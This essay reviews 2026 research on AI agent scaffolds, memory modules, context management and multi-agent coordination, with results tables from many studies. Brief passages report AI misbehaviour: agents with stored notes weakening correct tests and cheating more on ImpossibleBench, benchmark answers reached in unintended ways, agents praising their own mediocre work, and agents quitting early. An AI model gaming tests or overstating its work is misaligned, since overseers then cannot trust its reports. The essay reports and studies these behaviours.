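The December 2026 paper *Freehand* argues that a scaffold should give a model a shell, its own memory and a meter for time and cost, and leave every other decision to the model. Alfred and Bob (2026), in *The harness that decides least wins*, describe the paper as claiming that set workflows, fixed tools and automatic compaction help weaker models and hold back stronger ones. They tested part of this idea on eight small tasks with Claude Haiku 5.5 and the stronger Opus 5.5, comparing a scaffold that required the model to explore, plan, implement and verify with one that had no set workflow.

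Haiku passed 14 of 16 runs with the set workflow and all 16 without it, while Opus passed 15 with it and all 16 without it. All three failures were on a task in which the software took 35 seconds to build, and the scaffold with the set workflow stopped any command after 20 seconds. On the other seven tasks, both models passed every run with both scaffolds, so the set workflow could not have raised the weaker model's pass rate. The test did not reproduce the claim about weaker models, but the tasks were too easy for the result to count against that claim. The scaffold without the set workflow was 13% to 17% cheaper on those seven tasks.

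Dividing work among several agents also seems to stop helping once a single agent does well enough. *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, *Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2026) compared 260 combinations of models, tasks and ways of organising agents, with the same prompts, tools and computing budgets. How well one agent did alone was the best predictor of whether more agents would help. Above a certain level of success, more agents were unlikely to improve the result, and this threshold correctly predicted the effect in 94% of further tests on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench.

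## Experiments that add a memory module

Several studies from 2026 tested memory separately, which comparisons of whole scaffolds cannot do, by adding a memory module to an agent that could already attempt its tasks without one. Their results range from large gains to clear losses, and model strength explains only some of the difference.

### A notepad on long tasks

In *Beyond pass@1*, Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) gave ten open models 396 tasks in software, web research and document processing. The tasks would take a person anywhere from under five minutes to more than two hours. Each model attempted every task three times in a ReAct loop and three times in the same loop with a notepad, producing 23,392 completed runs.

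The notepad is an extra tool that the model can call at any step to save a short note. The scaffold puts all saved notes into the system prompt on every later turn. The model also receives the conversation history, so a note often repeats something the model can already read.

Khanal and colleagues gave partial credit by splitting each task into three to six subtasks with weights that add up to 1. An agent's score is the total weight of the subtasks it completes correctly. In one task about slow database queries, agents earned 0.25 for finding the cause, 0.35 for a fix that reduces the number of queries, 0.20 for keeping the data intact and 0.20 for passing the tests. The table shows average scores on the 198 tasks that would take a person more than half an hour.

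| Model | ReAct loop | With notepad | Change (before rounding) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.90 | 0.87 | −0.03 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.00 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.85 | 0.71 | −0.14 |
| GLM-4.5 Air | 0.76 | 0.73 | −0.03 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 (24B) | 0.71 | 0.58 | −0.13 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.59 | 0.59 | −0.01 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.58 | 0.55 | −0.03 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.36 | 0.28 | −0.08 |
| Mistral Nemo | 0.26 | 0.20 | −0.06 |
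| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.09 | 0.07 | −0.02 |

No model gained from the memory module. The researchers count four models as neutral and six as harmed, but three models lost the same 0.03, and one of these is counted as neutral and two as harmed. If the runs are independent, the standard error of each change is at most about 0.03, so the losses for Kimi K2.5 and Mistral Small are clearly real, but the smallest losses could be chance.

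These results do not fit the idea that memory helps weak models and leaves strong ones unchanged. The weak models did not gain from memory, although they had the most room to improve. Among the three strongest models, one stayed level, one dropped slightly, and one dropped more than any other model in the test.

Khanal and colleagues attribute the loss to overhead. Saving a note uses up a step, the notes lengthen every later prompt, and the scaffold stopped each run at 70 steps or 120,000 input tokens. They add that the harm falls mainly on models in the middle, which can use the notepad but can't absorb the overhead. Their scores do not support this claim about the middle, because Kimi K2.5 belongs to their top group and Mistral Nemo is the second weakest model. The overhead explanation is plausible, since two Llama models showed small gains in a preliminary analysis of the shorter tasks,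 where few notes pile up. A rerun with looser limits would show how much of the loss comes from the limits. The study included no closed models.

### Lessons from earlier phone tasks

The playbook in *MAPLE*, the phone agent mentioned earlier, carries lessons from one task to the next, whereas a notepad holds information about the current task. After each action, the model compares the screenshots from before and after and writes down a general fact about the app, such as what a gear icon opens. The playbook starts empty and fills as the agent works through the benchmark. On a new task, the scaffold searches for facts saved under the same kind of goal and on a similar screen, and a model condenses them into a short tip.

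The table shows success rates without and with the whole MAPLE scaffold, on 161 MobileWorld tasks and 116 AndroidWorld tasks.

| Model | MobileWorld | AndroidWorld |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma4-26B-A4B | 14.3% to 28.0% | 45.3% to 51.7% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 25.5% to 28.0% | 55.6% to 60.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash-Lite | 31.7% to 39.1% | 59.0% to 65.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 53.4% to 60.3% | 71.6% to 75.9% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 62.7% to 59.6% | 77.0% to 80.0% |
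| Claude Opus 4.8 | 63.4% to 63.4% | 77.6% to 81.9% |

On MobileWorld, the four lighter models gained and the two strongest did not, although the loss for Gemini 3.6 Flash was only five tasks. Opus 4.8 failed more than a third of the MobileWorld tasks, so a lack of room to improve cannot explain its result. On AndroidWorld, where it had fewer failures to fix, it gained about as much in log-odds (0.27) as the weakest model (0.26).

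The researchers think fixed guidance keeps strong models from useful trial and error, and as support they point out that both strong models took about one step fewer per MobileWorld task with the playbook. But runs also became shorter for three of the four lighter models, all of which improved, and Gemma's fell from 46 steps to 34. Shorter runs alone therefore don't show that the agent skipped something useful. Better evidence would be pairs of runs in which a strong model solved a task its own way without the playbook, but followed a tip and failed with it.

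The comparison also doesn't isolate the playbook, because the baseline lacked MAPLE's notes on the current task and its requirement to predict the effect of each action. With Gemini 3 Flash, MAPLE solved 7 more of the 44 tasks in which the agent has to ask the user for missing information, and only 4 more of the other 117. Facts about icons seem unlikely to explain much of the first gain, so the other components may have contributed.

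MAPLE's effect also depended on how much the model reasoned. With a minimal thinking budget, MAPLE lowered Gemini 3 Flash-Lite's MobileWorld success from 29.2% to 22.4%, but with a high budget it raised success from 31.7% to 39.1%. The memory complemented reasoning in this model, which had to think about the tips before it could benefit from them.

### Raw records and distilled lessons

The form of the stored text can matter more than whether an agent has a memory. In *AgentSpec*, Chen, Shen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 mini work as a courier in a simulated city, choosing orders and managing its time and its scooter's battery. The score was in-game profit per hour, averaged over three runs.

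In a ReAct loop, the agent scored 8.54 with a basic memory that returned raw records of earlier steps, and 30.67 with MemoryBank, which adds summaries and general lessons to those records. Switching from the basic memory to MemoryBank raised the score of an agent that planned before acting from 6.18 to 26.78. A memory that returned fragments of the raw history gave only modest gains, and one that stored only summaries brought the planning agent to 17.43. Even the lowest-scoring agents had a memory, so the large difference is between kinds of memory. That difference was measured on only one model, so it does not show whether stronger models need structured memory less.

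Chen, Shen and colleagues think raw records do harm because their repeated text crowds out the arithmetic. The basic memory repeated the full instructions and map for every step it recalled. In the transcript of one run with this memory, the courier had four minutes to complete an order. It calculated that the ride to the restaurant would take 3.7 minutes and set off, ignoring the ride of about 3.9 minutes from there to the customer. In a run with summaries, the courier had 16 minutes and a nearly flat battery, and correctly planned 7.7 minutes of charging and 4 minutes of riding. The two runs involved different orders, so they illustrate the explanation but don't test it.

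In the *REM* experiments on bug repair, Chen and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the earlier fix most closely related to each of 99 bugs and varied only the form in which they presented it. The agent solved 23 bugs without memory, 24 with the raw transcript of the fix, 23 with a prose summary, and 26 with a short document arranged under finding, understanding, fixing and checking the bug. These differences could be due to chance. The form made a much larger difference to how much of the text the agent used. It referred to 27% of the file and function names in the transcript, 46% of those in the summary and 65% of those in the document. The transcript also raised the cost by 70% and cut the average run from 70 turns to 50, so the agent explored less on its own but solved only one more bug than it did without memory.

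The most useful content of a memory may be advice on how to work. *Memory Transfer Learning* (2026) classified the cases in which lessons from other kinds of coding task turned a failure into a success. Most of the benefit came from guidance such as making small edits and writing one's own tests, and only 5.5% came from reusable algorithms.

### How much memory, and for which model

Jayaram, Isahagian and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Should an Agent Remember?*, tested different amounts of memory on models of very different strength. Each model wrote short lessons from its own earlier runs in AppWorld, and the scaffold merged near-duplicates into guidelines. The table shows success on 168 new tasks (164 for Gemma-4-31B).

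| Model | Guidelines | Without memory | With all guidelines | Failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 207 | 92.3% | 95.2% | 38% |
| GLM-5 | 72 | 87.5% | 87.5% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 191 | 79.8% | 89.3% | 47% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 87 | 63.4% | 64.6% | 3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 199 | 39.9% | 51.2% | 19% |

The gain does not change steadily with model strength. Jayaram and colleagues treat differences of fewer than about five tasks as noise, so the gain for GPT-5.5 is borderline and the gain for Gemma is indistinguishable from noise. Claude Opus 4.6, which they tested with only 12 guidelines, improved from 90.5% to 94.6%. On the hardest part of a second, more difficult set of tasks, where it had more room to improve, it went from 73.3% to 83.1%. Strong models can therefore gain from this kind of memory. But each model wrote its own guidelines, so a stronger model may gain partly because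 it writes better ones.

A longer list of guidelines helped one model and may have held back another. DeepSeek-V3.2 gained 2.9 points from a tidy list of 12 rules and 9.5 from all 191 guidelines, most of which recorded something that had come up only once. The much weaker gpt-oss-120b did best with about 29 guidelines: the 24 that had come up most often, plus about five chosen to suit each task. With these it scored 55.4%, solving seven more tasks than with its full set. The researchers conclude that a strong model can pick out what it needs from a long list, while a weak one is overwhelmed by it. However, seven tasks is not far above their noise threshold, and they chose the best setting using the same tasks on which they report results.

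A later test in IBM's own agent, CUGA, further supports the strong-model result. GLM-5.3-Flash's success rate, averaged over two runs per condition, rose from 87.8% to 93.2% when it was given all its guidelines, and both runs with memory beat both runs without. GLM-5 had started at almost the same success rate in the simpler scaffold but gained nothing, so a model's score without memory does not reliably predict whether memory will help it.

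Other memory designs helped the weaker model more. *LifeMem* (2026) groups past runs by the workflow they share. It raised GPT-4o-mini's average score across five kinds of task from 28.8 to 44.1, and that of the stronger DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp from 41.1 to 48.0. DeepSeek still scored less than half the maximum, so its smaller gain was not due to a lack of room to improve.

The clearest reversal is in the *REM* experiments, where three weaker Claude models did slightly better with memory and Opus 4.8 did worse. Sonnet 5, the only model that beat Opus 4.8 without memory, also fell from 52 solved bugs to 50. Poor retrieval does not fully explain Opus 4.8's loss, because it solved 47 bugs without memory and only 42 when Chen and colleagues supplied the correct earlier fix. They think the document displaced the model's own reasoning on bugs it would have found unaided. Opus 4.8 did worse in all four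 memory conditions, but the researchers compared each with the same single run without memory. If that run went unusually well, all four conditions would look harmful.

Differences in what the memories contain may explain why strong models gained in AppWorld but not in *REM*. AppWorld guidelines describe how particular apps behave, which even a capable model may have to discover by trial and error. A *REM* document about another bug mostly gives hints about where to look and what to change, which a strong model can often work out from the code.

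### Memories that mislead

Irrelevant text did little damage in the *REM* experiments. Given a summary of an unrelated fix, Sonnet 4.5 used only 3% of the names in it and solved 23 bugs, the same number as without memory. A memory that looks relevant but is wrong can do more harm, because the agent acts on it. In Jayaram and colleagues' study, one guideline was to keep requesting pages of results until a page had fewer items than the limit. The agent assumed the limit was 20 when the default was 5, so it mistook the first page of five items for the last and failed a task it had previously passed. The guideline led to this failure even though many separate runs had produced it.

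Outdated lessons cause similar failures. *Experience Rot* (2026) used tasks that agents could rarely complete without earlier experience of the software, and changed the software after they had learned to use it. The old experience became much less useful whether the scaffold stored it as a conversation, a file, retrieved notes or a reusable script. Agents with notes lost less of the benefit than agents with the full conversation, and checked the documentation 24% to 34% of the time, compared with 2% for agents with the full conversation.

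Memory can also entrench an agent's mistakes. In long AI research tasks, *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) found runs in which stored experience kept the agent committed to an earlier wrong judgement, or to a reasonable direction when a fresh start would have done better. An average gain can hide runs that memory made worse. *EmbodiExp* (2026) tested agents that act in physical surroundings and reports that, over 300 pairs of runs, stored experience turned 62 failures into successes and 8 successes into failures.

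A memory module can also conflict with the habits of a small model. Chen, Shen and colleagues trained a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters on the courier task by reinforcement learning. Before training, replacing the basic memory with MemoryBank raised the model's hourly profit in a ReAct loop from 0 to 2.90. After ordinary training, the same replacement lowered profit from 5.62 to 4.03. When the training included regular summaries of the history, MemoryBank raised profit again, from 5.83 to 7.07. The trained model had apparently learned to act on one kind of input, and the new memory changed that input. This suggests that *REM*'s losses for Opus 4.8 could reflect how the model learned to repair bugs as well as how capable it is.

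Memory can also cause harm that success rates miss. In *The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues, 2026), agents repaired outdated tests and wrote memory notes as they worked. In later sessions, agents with these notes weakened correct tests that had caught broken safeguards. The notes also increased cheating on ImpossibleBench, a set of coding tasks that an agent can pass only by cheating. This increase was larger for the stronger Claude Sonnet and Opus models. On a benchmark that checks only whether tests pass, some of this behaviour could look like a gain from memory.

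## Long tasks where notes and memory still help frontier models

In many of the memory experiments, the model could already see or work out what its memory contained. Khanal and colleagues' notepad often repeated the transcript, and a strong coding model could find many bugs without hints from earlier fixes. Records should remain more useful to strong models when the agent has no other source for the information.

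Two limits create that situation even for the strongest models. First, a model's weights contain nothing that happened after training ended. Claude Opus 5 has a knowledge cutoff of May 2026, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, so it can know about a repair it tried an hour ago only from text in its context window. Second, that window is finite. Willison (2026), a software developer, writes that context windows have grown little in two years, generally stop at about a million tokens and often give better results below 200,000. Large jobs go far beyond that. Anthropic reports that the agents that wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem produced about six billion tokens, enough to fill a million-token window 6,000 times.

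Outside records can therefore help when a job's history no longer fits in the context window, when work resumes in a new session, when a later task depends on something learned in an earlier one, or when several agents work on the same job.

### When the history outgrows the window

Fan and colleagues, whose to-do list did not help the stronger models solve more bugs, also tested five context-management policies in the same scaffold, with windows of 32,000, 64,000, 96,000 and 128,000 tokens. One policy never shortened the history, so a run failed if it overflowed the window. The other four deleted old tool output, deleted it but let the model retrieve it, summarised the oldest history, or combined all of these. The table shows success on SWE-bench Verified without context management and with the combined policy.

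| Model | 32,000 tokens | 64,000 tokens | 96,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3 30B | 9.4% to 21.2% | 20.8% to 25.8% | 24.0% to 24.8% | 24.8% to 25.2% |
| Nemotron-3 120B | 11.4% to 42.2% | 34.0% to 41.8% | 39.6% to 43.4% | 40.2% to 44.0% |
| Nemotron-3 550B | 6.4% to 55.6% | 29.4% to 63.4% | 51.0% to 66.8% | 59.8% to 65.8% |
| Mistral-Medium-3.5 128B | 12.6% to 63.8% | 52.8% to 66.0% | 66.2% to 68.6% | 67.4% to 68.6% |

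The gain, averaged over the models and the four policies that shortened the history, fell from 35.7 percentage points with the smallest window to 15.9, 5.5 and then 2.7 with the largest. On Terminal-Bench it fell from 9.5 points to 2.8. The gain shrank as fewer runs overflowed the window. Without context management, 78.7% of SWE-bench runs overflowed the smallest window and 8.7% overflowed the largest. Most runs with the smallest window ended while the model was still looking for the faulty code. No run overflowed with any of the four policies.

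With the smallest window, the strongest Nemotron model gained most from context management and the weakest gained least, the reverse of the to-do list's effect in the same scaffold. The difference is just as clear in log-odds (2.91 for the 550B model and 0.95 for the 30B). Without context management, the 550B model solved fewer bugs than the 30B model. Its runs are longer, with a median of 70 to 74 turns in the largest window compared with about 40 for the 30B model, so a small window cut off more of its work.

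How much a model needs this help depends on its strength and on how quickly its way of working fills the window. The Mistral model was about as good as the 550B Nemotron at fixing these bugs, but in the 64,000-token window it gained 13 points and the Nemotron gained 34.

Written notes also contributed little to the large gains, which came mostly from having room to continue. In the smallest window, deleting old tool output without summarizing it raised the 550B model's success rate from 6.4% to 51.4%. Summaries raised it to 58.4%, but they did slightly worse than deletion for two of the other models and were only 1.4 points better on average across all four.

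In the largest window, the combined policy made a significant difference only for the 550B model, which gained 6 points on SWE-bench and 10 on Terminal-Bench. The other three gained between 0.4 and 3.8 points on SWE-bench, which chance could explain. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, 2026) cites work by Bjarnason and others in which coding agents' SWE-bench Verified scores varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points across ten identical runs.

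Giving models a tool to retrieve deleted material did not help. With retrieval, success was higher in 15 comparisons, lower in 14 and the same in 3, and the average difference was −0.36 points. In more than half of the settings where the tool was available, no model called it. The 550B and Mistral models hardly ever used it. The 30B model used it most, and in the setting where it called the tool most often (about four times per task), it scored 3.4 points lower than without the tool.

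A coding agent can usually reopen a file or rerun a command, and the result will be more current than a stored copy. The deletion policy also removed only tool output, so the model's statements about what it had tried stayed in the transcript. The null result therefore shows that agents do not need an archive of old output, but the experiment did not test what happens when an agent loses the record of its failed repairs.

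Lewis (2026), in *Same Model, Different Harness*, also found that the gain disappears in a large window. The main experiment ran Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a small open model, in two configurations of a scaffold. In the plain configuration, the model saw the whole transcript and the run stopped when the window was full. In the other, the scaffold started shortening old tool results once the prompt filled half the window. It kept the four newest results whole and only the beginning and end of older ones, with a length limit that halved each time a result's age doubled. It also sent the model a reminder after repeated failures or repeated reading without an edit, and corrected a few predictable command problems.

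In one run on a bug in the web framework Django, the scaffold detected that the model was repeating itself and prompted it to change its approach. The scaffold later cut an old result from 26,684 characters to 512. The table shows how many tasks the agent solved in each configuration.

| Benchmark | Window (tokens) | Plain transcript | With the changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, 169 tasks | 20,480 | 43 | 72 |
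| SWE-bench Verified, 169 tasks | 43,008 | 76 | 87 |
| SWE-bench Verified, 169 tasks | 262,144 | 102 | 101 |
| SWE-bench Pro, 316 tasks | 49,152 | 31 | 72 |
| SWE-bench Pro, 316 tasks | 262,144 | 101 | 99 |

In the smallest window, the changes helped about as much as doubling the window did. They let the model take about twice as many turns, because many of the plain runs had hit the limit. In the largest window, fewer than 1% of runs hit the limit, and the advantage disappeared. Lewis ran the window sizes at different times, so comparisons between rows are less reliable than comparisons within them.

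On a third benchmark, FeatureBench, some benefit remained with the large window. The average share of required tests that the agent's code passed rose from 23.9% to 30.7%, although both configurations fully solved only 5 of the 183 tasks. Nearly all of these runs fitted in the window, so the reminders or the shorter view may have helped in some way other than keeping the run within it. The two configurations also used different versions of the scaffold.

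In the 20,480-token window, the same changes raised the number of solved tasks from 22 to 53 for Devstral, from 32 to 54 for Qwen3.8 and from 16 to 25 for a Nemotron model. All four are open models that Lewis ran in compressed form, so the study doesn't cover the strongest closed models.

The choice of scaffold made little difference to three larger open models with a million-token window. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) ran GLM-5.3, Kimi K3 and Inkling on 642 tasks in three scaffolds, including mini-SWE-agent, which never trims its history. The scaffold explained 0.29% of the variation in whether an attempt succeeded, and the model explained 2.65%. These shares are small partly because most of the variation comes from the tasks and from chance. If about half of the attempts succeed, 0.29% corresponds to a standard deviation of nearly 3 percentage points between scaffolds, still far below the gains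 in small windows. Liu and Han found a similar result on 150 data-analysis tasks, where mini-SWE-agent and two scaffolds with automatic compaction averaged within about a percentage point of each other.

Newer models also get more out of a window of the same size. On a test of finding several items in a million tokens of text, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 76% and the earlier Sonnet 4.5 scored 18.5%, according to InfoQ (2026). Some models learn to keep their own history short, like the one in *Context as a Tool* (2025), which stayed at around 35,000 tokens on tasks where a ReAct loop filled its window. Both developments let an agent work longer before it needs outside help with its history, but a long enough job will still require that help.

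### Resuming work in a new session

A larger context window does not help an agent remember earlier sessions if each session starts with an empty window. Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (2025) compares this problem to a software project staffed by engineers working in shifts, where each new engineer arrives with no memory of the previous shift. Its solution is to have the agent write records in every session for use in the next.

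A prompt used only in the first session turns the agent into an "initializer" that sets up the project. It expands a short request, such as one for a copy of the claude.ai website, into a detailed list of features. Maxim AI's *The Discipline Layer* describes a list of more than 200 entries for that website, all marked as failing. The initializer also writes a script to start the development environment, creates a progress file, and saves a first version of the project in Git, a system that records changes to files.

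In each later session, a coding agent follows the same routine:

1. It reads the progress file and the Git history to find out where the work stands, and starts the application with the script.
2. It chooses one unfinished feature and builds it completely.
3. It tests the feature in a web browser, as a user would.
4. It marks the feature as passing, saves the change in Git and updates the progress file for the next session.

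The agent may change only the field that shows whether a feature passes, according to Seven Mental, a site that summarises the design. The feature list is in JSON, a strict data format, because the models were less likely to overwrite JSON than ordinary formatted text. These restrictions suggest that the developers did not fully trust the 2025 models to maintain their own records.

The feature list stops an agent from deciding that a half-built website is finished. Git shows which changes earlier sessions made and lets the agent undo a bad one. The progress file can hold what the code doesn't show, such as an approach an earlier session tried and abandoned.

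A stronger model could work out from the application and its code which features exist and which are broken, but not what the user originally asked for or which approaches were abandoned without leaving a trace. So the restrictions and the fixed routine seem more likely to become unnecessary than the requirements and the record of failures. For newer models, Anthropic later stopped deliberately clearing the context window partway through a job, which removes one reason for handing work over, but an agent that resumes a project the next day still needs the handoff.

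The design is a working method, not a controlled experiment. It combines a plan, two kinds of record and required testing, so its success cannot show how much each part contributes or whether newer models need them less.

### Whether better models use the same notes better

Some of the most direct comparisons of model generations come from Anthropic, which makes the models. Its *Agent Harness Design* (2026) reports results on BrowseComp, a test of how well agents find information on the web. The agents used compaction, which lets them continue searching after they fill their context window. Sonnet 4.5 stayed at 43% no matter how large its compaction budget was, while Opus 4.5 rose to 68% and Opus 4.6 to 84% with the same set-up.

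Extra room to search did not help Sonnet 4.5 but helped the two Opus models a good deal, as it would if stronger models benefit more from it. Anthropic attributes the improvement to newer models choosing better what to remember. But a model that is better at searching would also make more progress with extra room, even if its summaries were no better. Testing the models with each other's summaries would help separate the two explanations.

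Sonnet 4.5 did benefit from another form of memory. When it could write findings to files and read them later, its accuracy on BrowseComp-Plus, a related benchmark, rose from 60.4% to 67.2%. There is no matching figure for a stronger model, so this shows only that the files helped Sonnet 4.5. Opus 4.6 gained from controlling what entered its context window. When the scaffold let it write and run code to filter search results before reading them, its BrowseComp accuracy rose from 45.3% to 61.6%.

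Long games show more plainly how the notes have changed. Anthropic gave several generations of Claude a folder for notes while they played Pokémon, a game in which the player trains creatures and wins badges by beating gym leaders. After 14,000 steps, Sonnet 3.5 had written 31 files and was still in the second town. It had mostly recorded what other characters said, and two of its files were near-duplicates about the same caterpillar creatures. At the same point, Opus 4.6 had three badges and only 10 files, sorted into folders. One file contained lessons from its own failures, such as how to beat an opponent that puts its target to sleep and which wall of a maze had no gaps.

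The later notes contain facts that the agent had to discover by playing, and they are short enough to be useful, so Opus 4.6 plausibly got more from its folder. The comparison doesn't prove this, because Opus 4.6 might have been far ahead even without notes, and Anthropic gives no result for either model without the folder.

When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it reported results on Slay the Spire, a card game in which players build up a deck as they go. Access to persistent files improved Fable 5's performance three times as much as it improved that of the earlier Opus 4.8. Most studies do not compare how much memory helps models of different strengths, and this result suggests that it helps stronger models more. It is hard to tell how much the difference matters without the underlying scores, because three times a tiny gain could still be small and the ratio might change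 on another scale.

According to the same announcement, earlier Claude models needed a complex helper scaffold to play Pokémon, while Fable 5 finished Pokémon FireRed using only screenshots, without maps, navigation aids or extra game-state data. Those aids made up for difficulty in seeing and finding the way, which a better model can overcome by itself. A file of lessons from earlier games, however, contains information that the model has no other way to know. A model can therefore need fewer aids than its predecessors and still make better use of notes.

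An independent team, Cheng and others, also found a large advantage for organised memory in Slay the Spire 2. Their agent keeps a structured memory instead of a growing transcript. The Decoder reports that it won 6 of 10 games, while two public agents that kept the whole transcript each lost all 5 of theirs. All three used Gemini 3.1 Pro for strategic decisions, so the difference came from the scaffolds. The transcript agents also sent 66 to 90 times as many tokens per point scored. The scaffolds differed in other ways too, and 20 games is a small sample, but the result is consistent with *AgentSpec*, where distilled lessons helped more than raw records.

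The stored memories were much less useful to other models. The team tried two other models, and neither won a game. The memories seemed tied to the model that had written them, which complicates the idea that a better model simply makes better use of the same notes. A note may leave out what the model that wrote it would do anyway, or assume a way of playing that another model does not follow. In the Pokémon and BrowseComp results, each model wrote its own notes or summaries, so the stronger models may have gained from writing them better, reading them better, or a closer match between how they wrote and how they read.

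Khanal and colleagues found no such complement, as their notepad helped none of their models. Their runs lasted at most 70 steps, with much of the history still in context at the end, whereas the Pokémon agents had taken 14,000 steps. Task length could explain much of the difference, and so could the choice of models, since the notepad study included only open ones.

Some coding agents, such as the Confucius Code Agent (Wong and others, 2025), also have long-term memory. Work on these systems rarely shows whether memory helps stronger models less. Fan and colleagues point out that developers generally improve the whole system together, and that few compare the same component across stronger and weaker models or across context window sizes.

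### Records shared by many agents

When several agents share a job, no agent automatically knows what the others are doing. Even a highly skilled agent cannot deduce that another began the same task a minute ago, so it has to ask or check a shared record.

The code itself can provide much of that record. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how Carlini had 16 agents write a C compiler, a program that translates C code into processor instructions. They worked on one codebase without active human direction, over nearly 2,000 sessions that cost about $20,000. The resulting compiler was 100,000 lines long and could build the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system.

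A shared collection of files was not enough at first for agents working on the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Mathematicians have had a proof since 1995, and the agents had to write it in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. In the first attempts, dozens of agents made some progress, then lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively. DAPLab (2026), a Columbia University group, adds that they duplicated work.

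The project succeeded after Anthropic moved the agents to Prove2Me, a platform developed at Columbia. It keeps a graph that links each mathematical statement to the smaller statements its proof depends on. An agent could split a hard statement into parts, and other agents could look up which unproved parts were ready to work on. Each statement also had a description in ordinary language, so agents could search for existing results. In 11 days the agents proved the theorem in 13 million lines of Lean.

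This is evidence that a shared record can help even a leading model a great deal. It doesn't show how much the graph alone contributed, because Prove2Me also put statements and proofs in separate files, which made checking faster and let agents work without editing the same file. The early attempts also contributed about 7% of the substantive lines in the final proof.

Two months later, a much larger team of agents reproduced the proof without Prove2Me. Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, used one lead agent and 999 helpers, all running an early version of Fable 5.2. The agents shared two general-purpose tools: a Git repository for the Lean files and plans, and a database for instructions, notes and tracking which tasks were claimed or finished. They completed the proof in 28.7 hours with a third as many output tokens as the original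 team, and their proof was one seventh as long as the original.

The specialised graph was no longer necessary, but the scaffold still included a shared record. Prove2Me gave agents a structure designed for proofs, while the database let them decide what to write down and how to organise it. If the newer model was better at organising shared information, a simpler scaffold could have been enough.

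Other differences between the two runs make that conclusion uncertain. Martin and colleagues gave the agents 60 statements to prove, 59 of them milestones on the way to the theorem, along with a one-sentence sketch of the route and 47 results already proved in the first project. The milestones partly served as a plan because they divided the problem for the agents. The scaffold also sent the lead 19 reminders of the time left, each encouraging it to continue. Martin and colleagues did no comparison run without the database, so the experiment cannot show how much the shared notes contributed.

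The 1,000 agents wrote a third of six billion output tokens, an average of about two million each. That is more than a million-token window could hold, even before counting what they read, so many of the agents probably had to deal with a history too long for the window as well as with one another.

Dividing the work adds little where one agent already does well, as Kim and colleagues' results would predict. Anthropic reports that Opus 4.6's best score on BrowseComp rose from 83.73% to 86.57% when it could pass parts of a search to subagents, each with a fresh context window. Anthropic corrected both scores for answers that the agents had reached in unintended ways.

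Shared notes alone also cannot make agents coordinate well. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that agents work together efficiently when one treats another like a tool, with a clear request and a clear result, but currently struggle as long-lived equals with their own goals and no clear hierarchy. The 1,000-agent team was closer to the first arrangement because it had a lead and its job could be split into separate statements that a computer could check. A shared database may help less when each agent's work depends on decisions that the others have not yet made.

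## Reports from developers who removed scaffolding

When a new model comes out, a developer can delete part of a scaffold to check whether it still helps. Developers who publish accounts of these tests know one system closely, but they describe few runs and judge the results knowing which version produced them. The fullest accounts come from Anthropic and OpenAI, which benefit if a new model appears to need less help. Both companies also offer their own scaffolds, so they have some reason to defend those too.

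### Anthropic's application builder

*Harness design for long-running application development*, published by an Anthropic engineer in March 2026, describes a scaffold that builds whole web applications over several hours without human help. It grew out of an earlier Anthropic design that used a feature list and a progress file and ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5. As that model's context window filled, it began to wrap up its work even when much remained to be done, a habit Anthropic calls "context anxiety".

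Compaction did not stop the habit, because it did not give the agent a clean start. The scaffold therefore used context resets, in which a fresh agent picked up the work from a handoff file. The resets solved the problem but used extra tokens and time, and the handoff file could omit something the next agent needed.

Opus 4.5 largely stopped finishing early, so the engineer removed the resets and let the agents work in one continuous session with automatic compaction. Anthropic's accounts differ on the details. *Scaling Managed Agents* later reported that the behaviour was "gone" with Opus 4.5 and that the resets "had become dead weight". But in the talk *How to Build Agents That Run for Hours (Without Losing the Plot)*, two Anthropic employees, Prabaker and Wilson (2026), said that Opus 4.5 had the behaviour and Opus 4.6 did not. All three accounts agree that a newer model made the resets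 unnecessary. A count of early finishes for each model would show when that happened and how completely.

While removing the resets, the engineer added new parts to the scaffold, each to address a failure seen in earlier runs. Users had previously needed to supply a detailed specification, so the engineer added a planner agent that expanded a request of one to four sentences into a full specification. The planner left out most technical detail because an early mistake would carry through everything built on it. Wilson said the older design had this weakness because it could list hundreds of features in advance and commit later sessions to bad design decisions.

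A generator agent then built one feature at a time, in stages called sprints, to keep each piece of work small enough for the model to handle coherently. Because agents tend to praise their own mediocre work, a separate evaluator agent clicked through the application in a browser as a user would. Before each sprint, the two agents agreed in writing on what would count as done.

The engineer asked Opus 4.5 for a program for making simple video games, once as a single agent and once in the full scaffold. The single agent produced an editor that looked plausible, but the characters in its games did not respond to the controls. In the scaffold, the planner turned the one-sentence request into a plan for 16 features over ten sprints, and the finished program could run a playable game. The scaffolded run cost more than 20 times as much as the single agent's, and Prabaker and Wilson put it at about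 six hours and $200. The comparison covers only one request, and a single agent with the same budget might also have found the broken controls.

The engineer first tried to simplify the scaffold by cutting it radically and adding several new ideas at the same time. The results did not match the original's, and with so many changes it was hard to tell which parts had mattered. After that, the engineer removed one component at a time.

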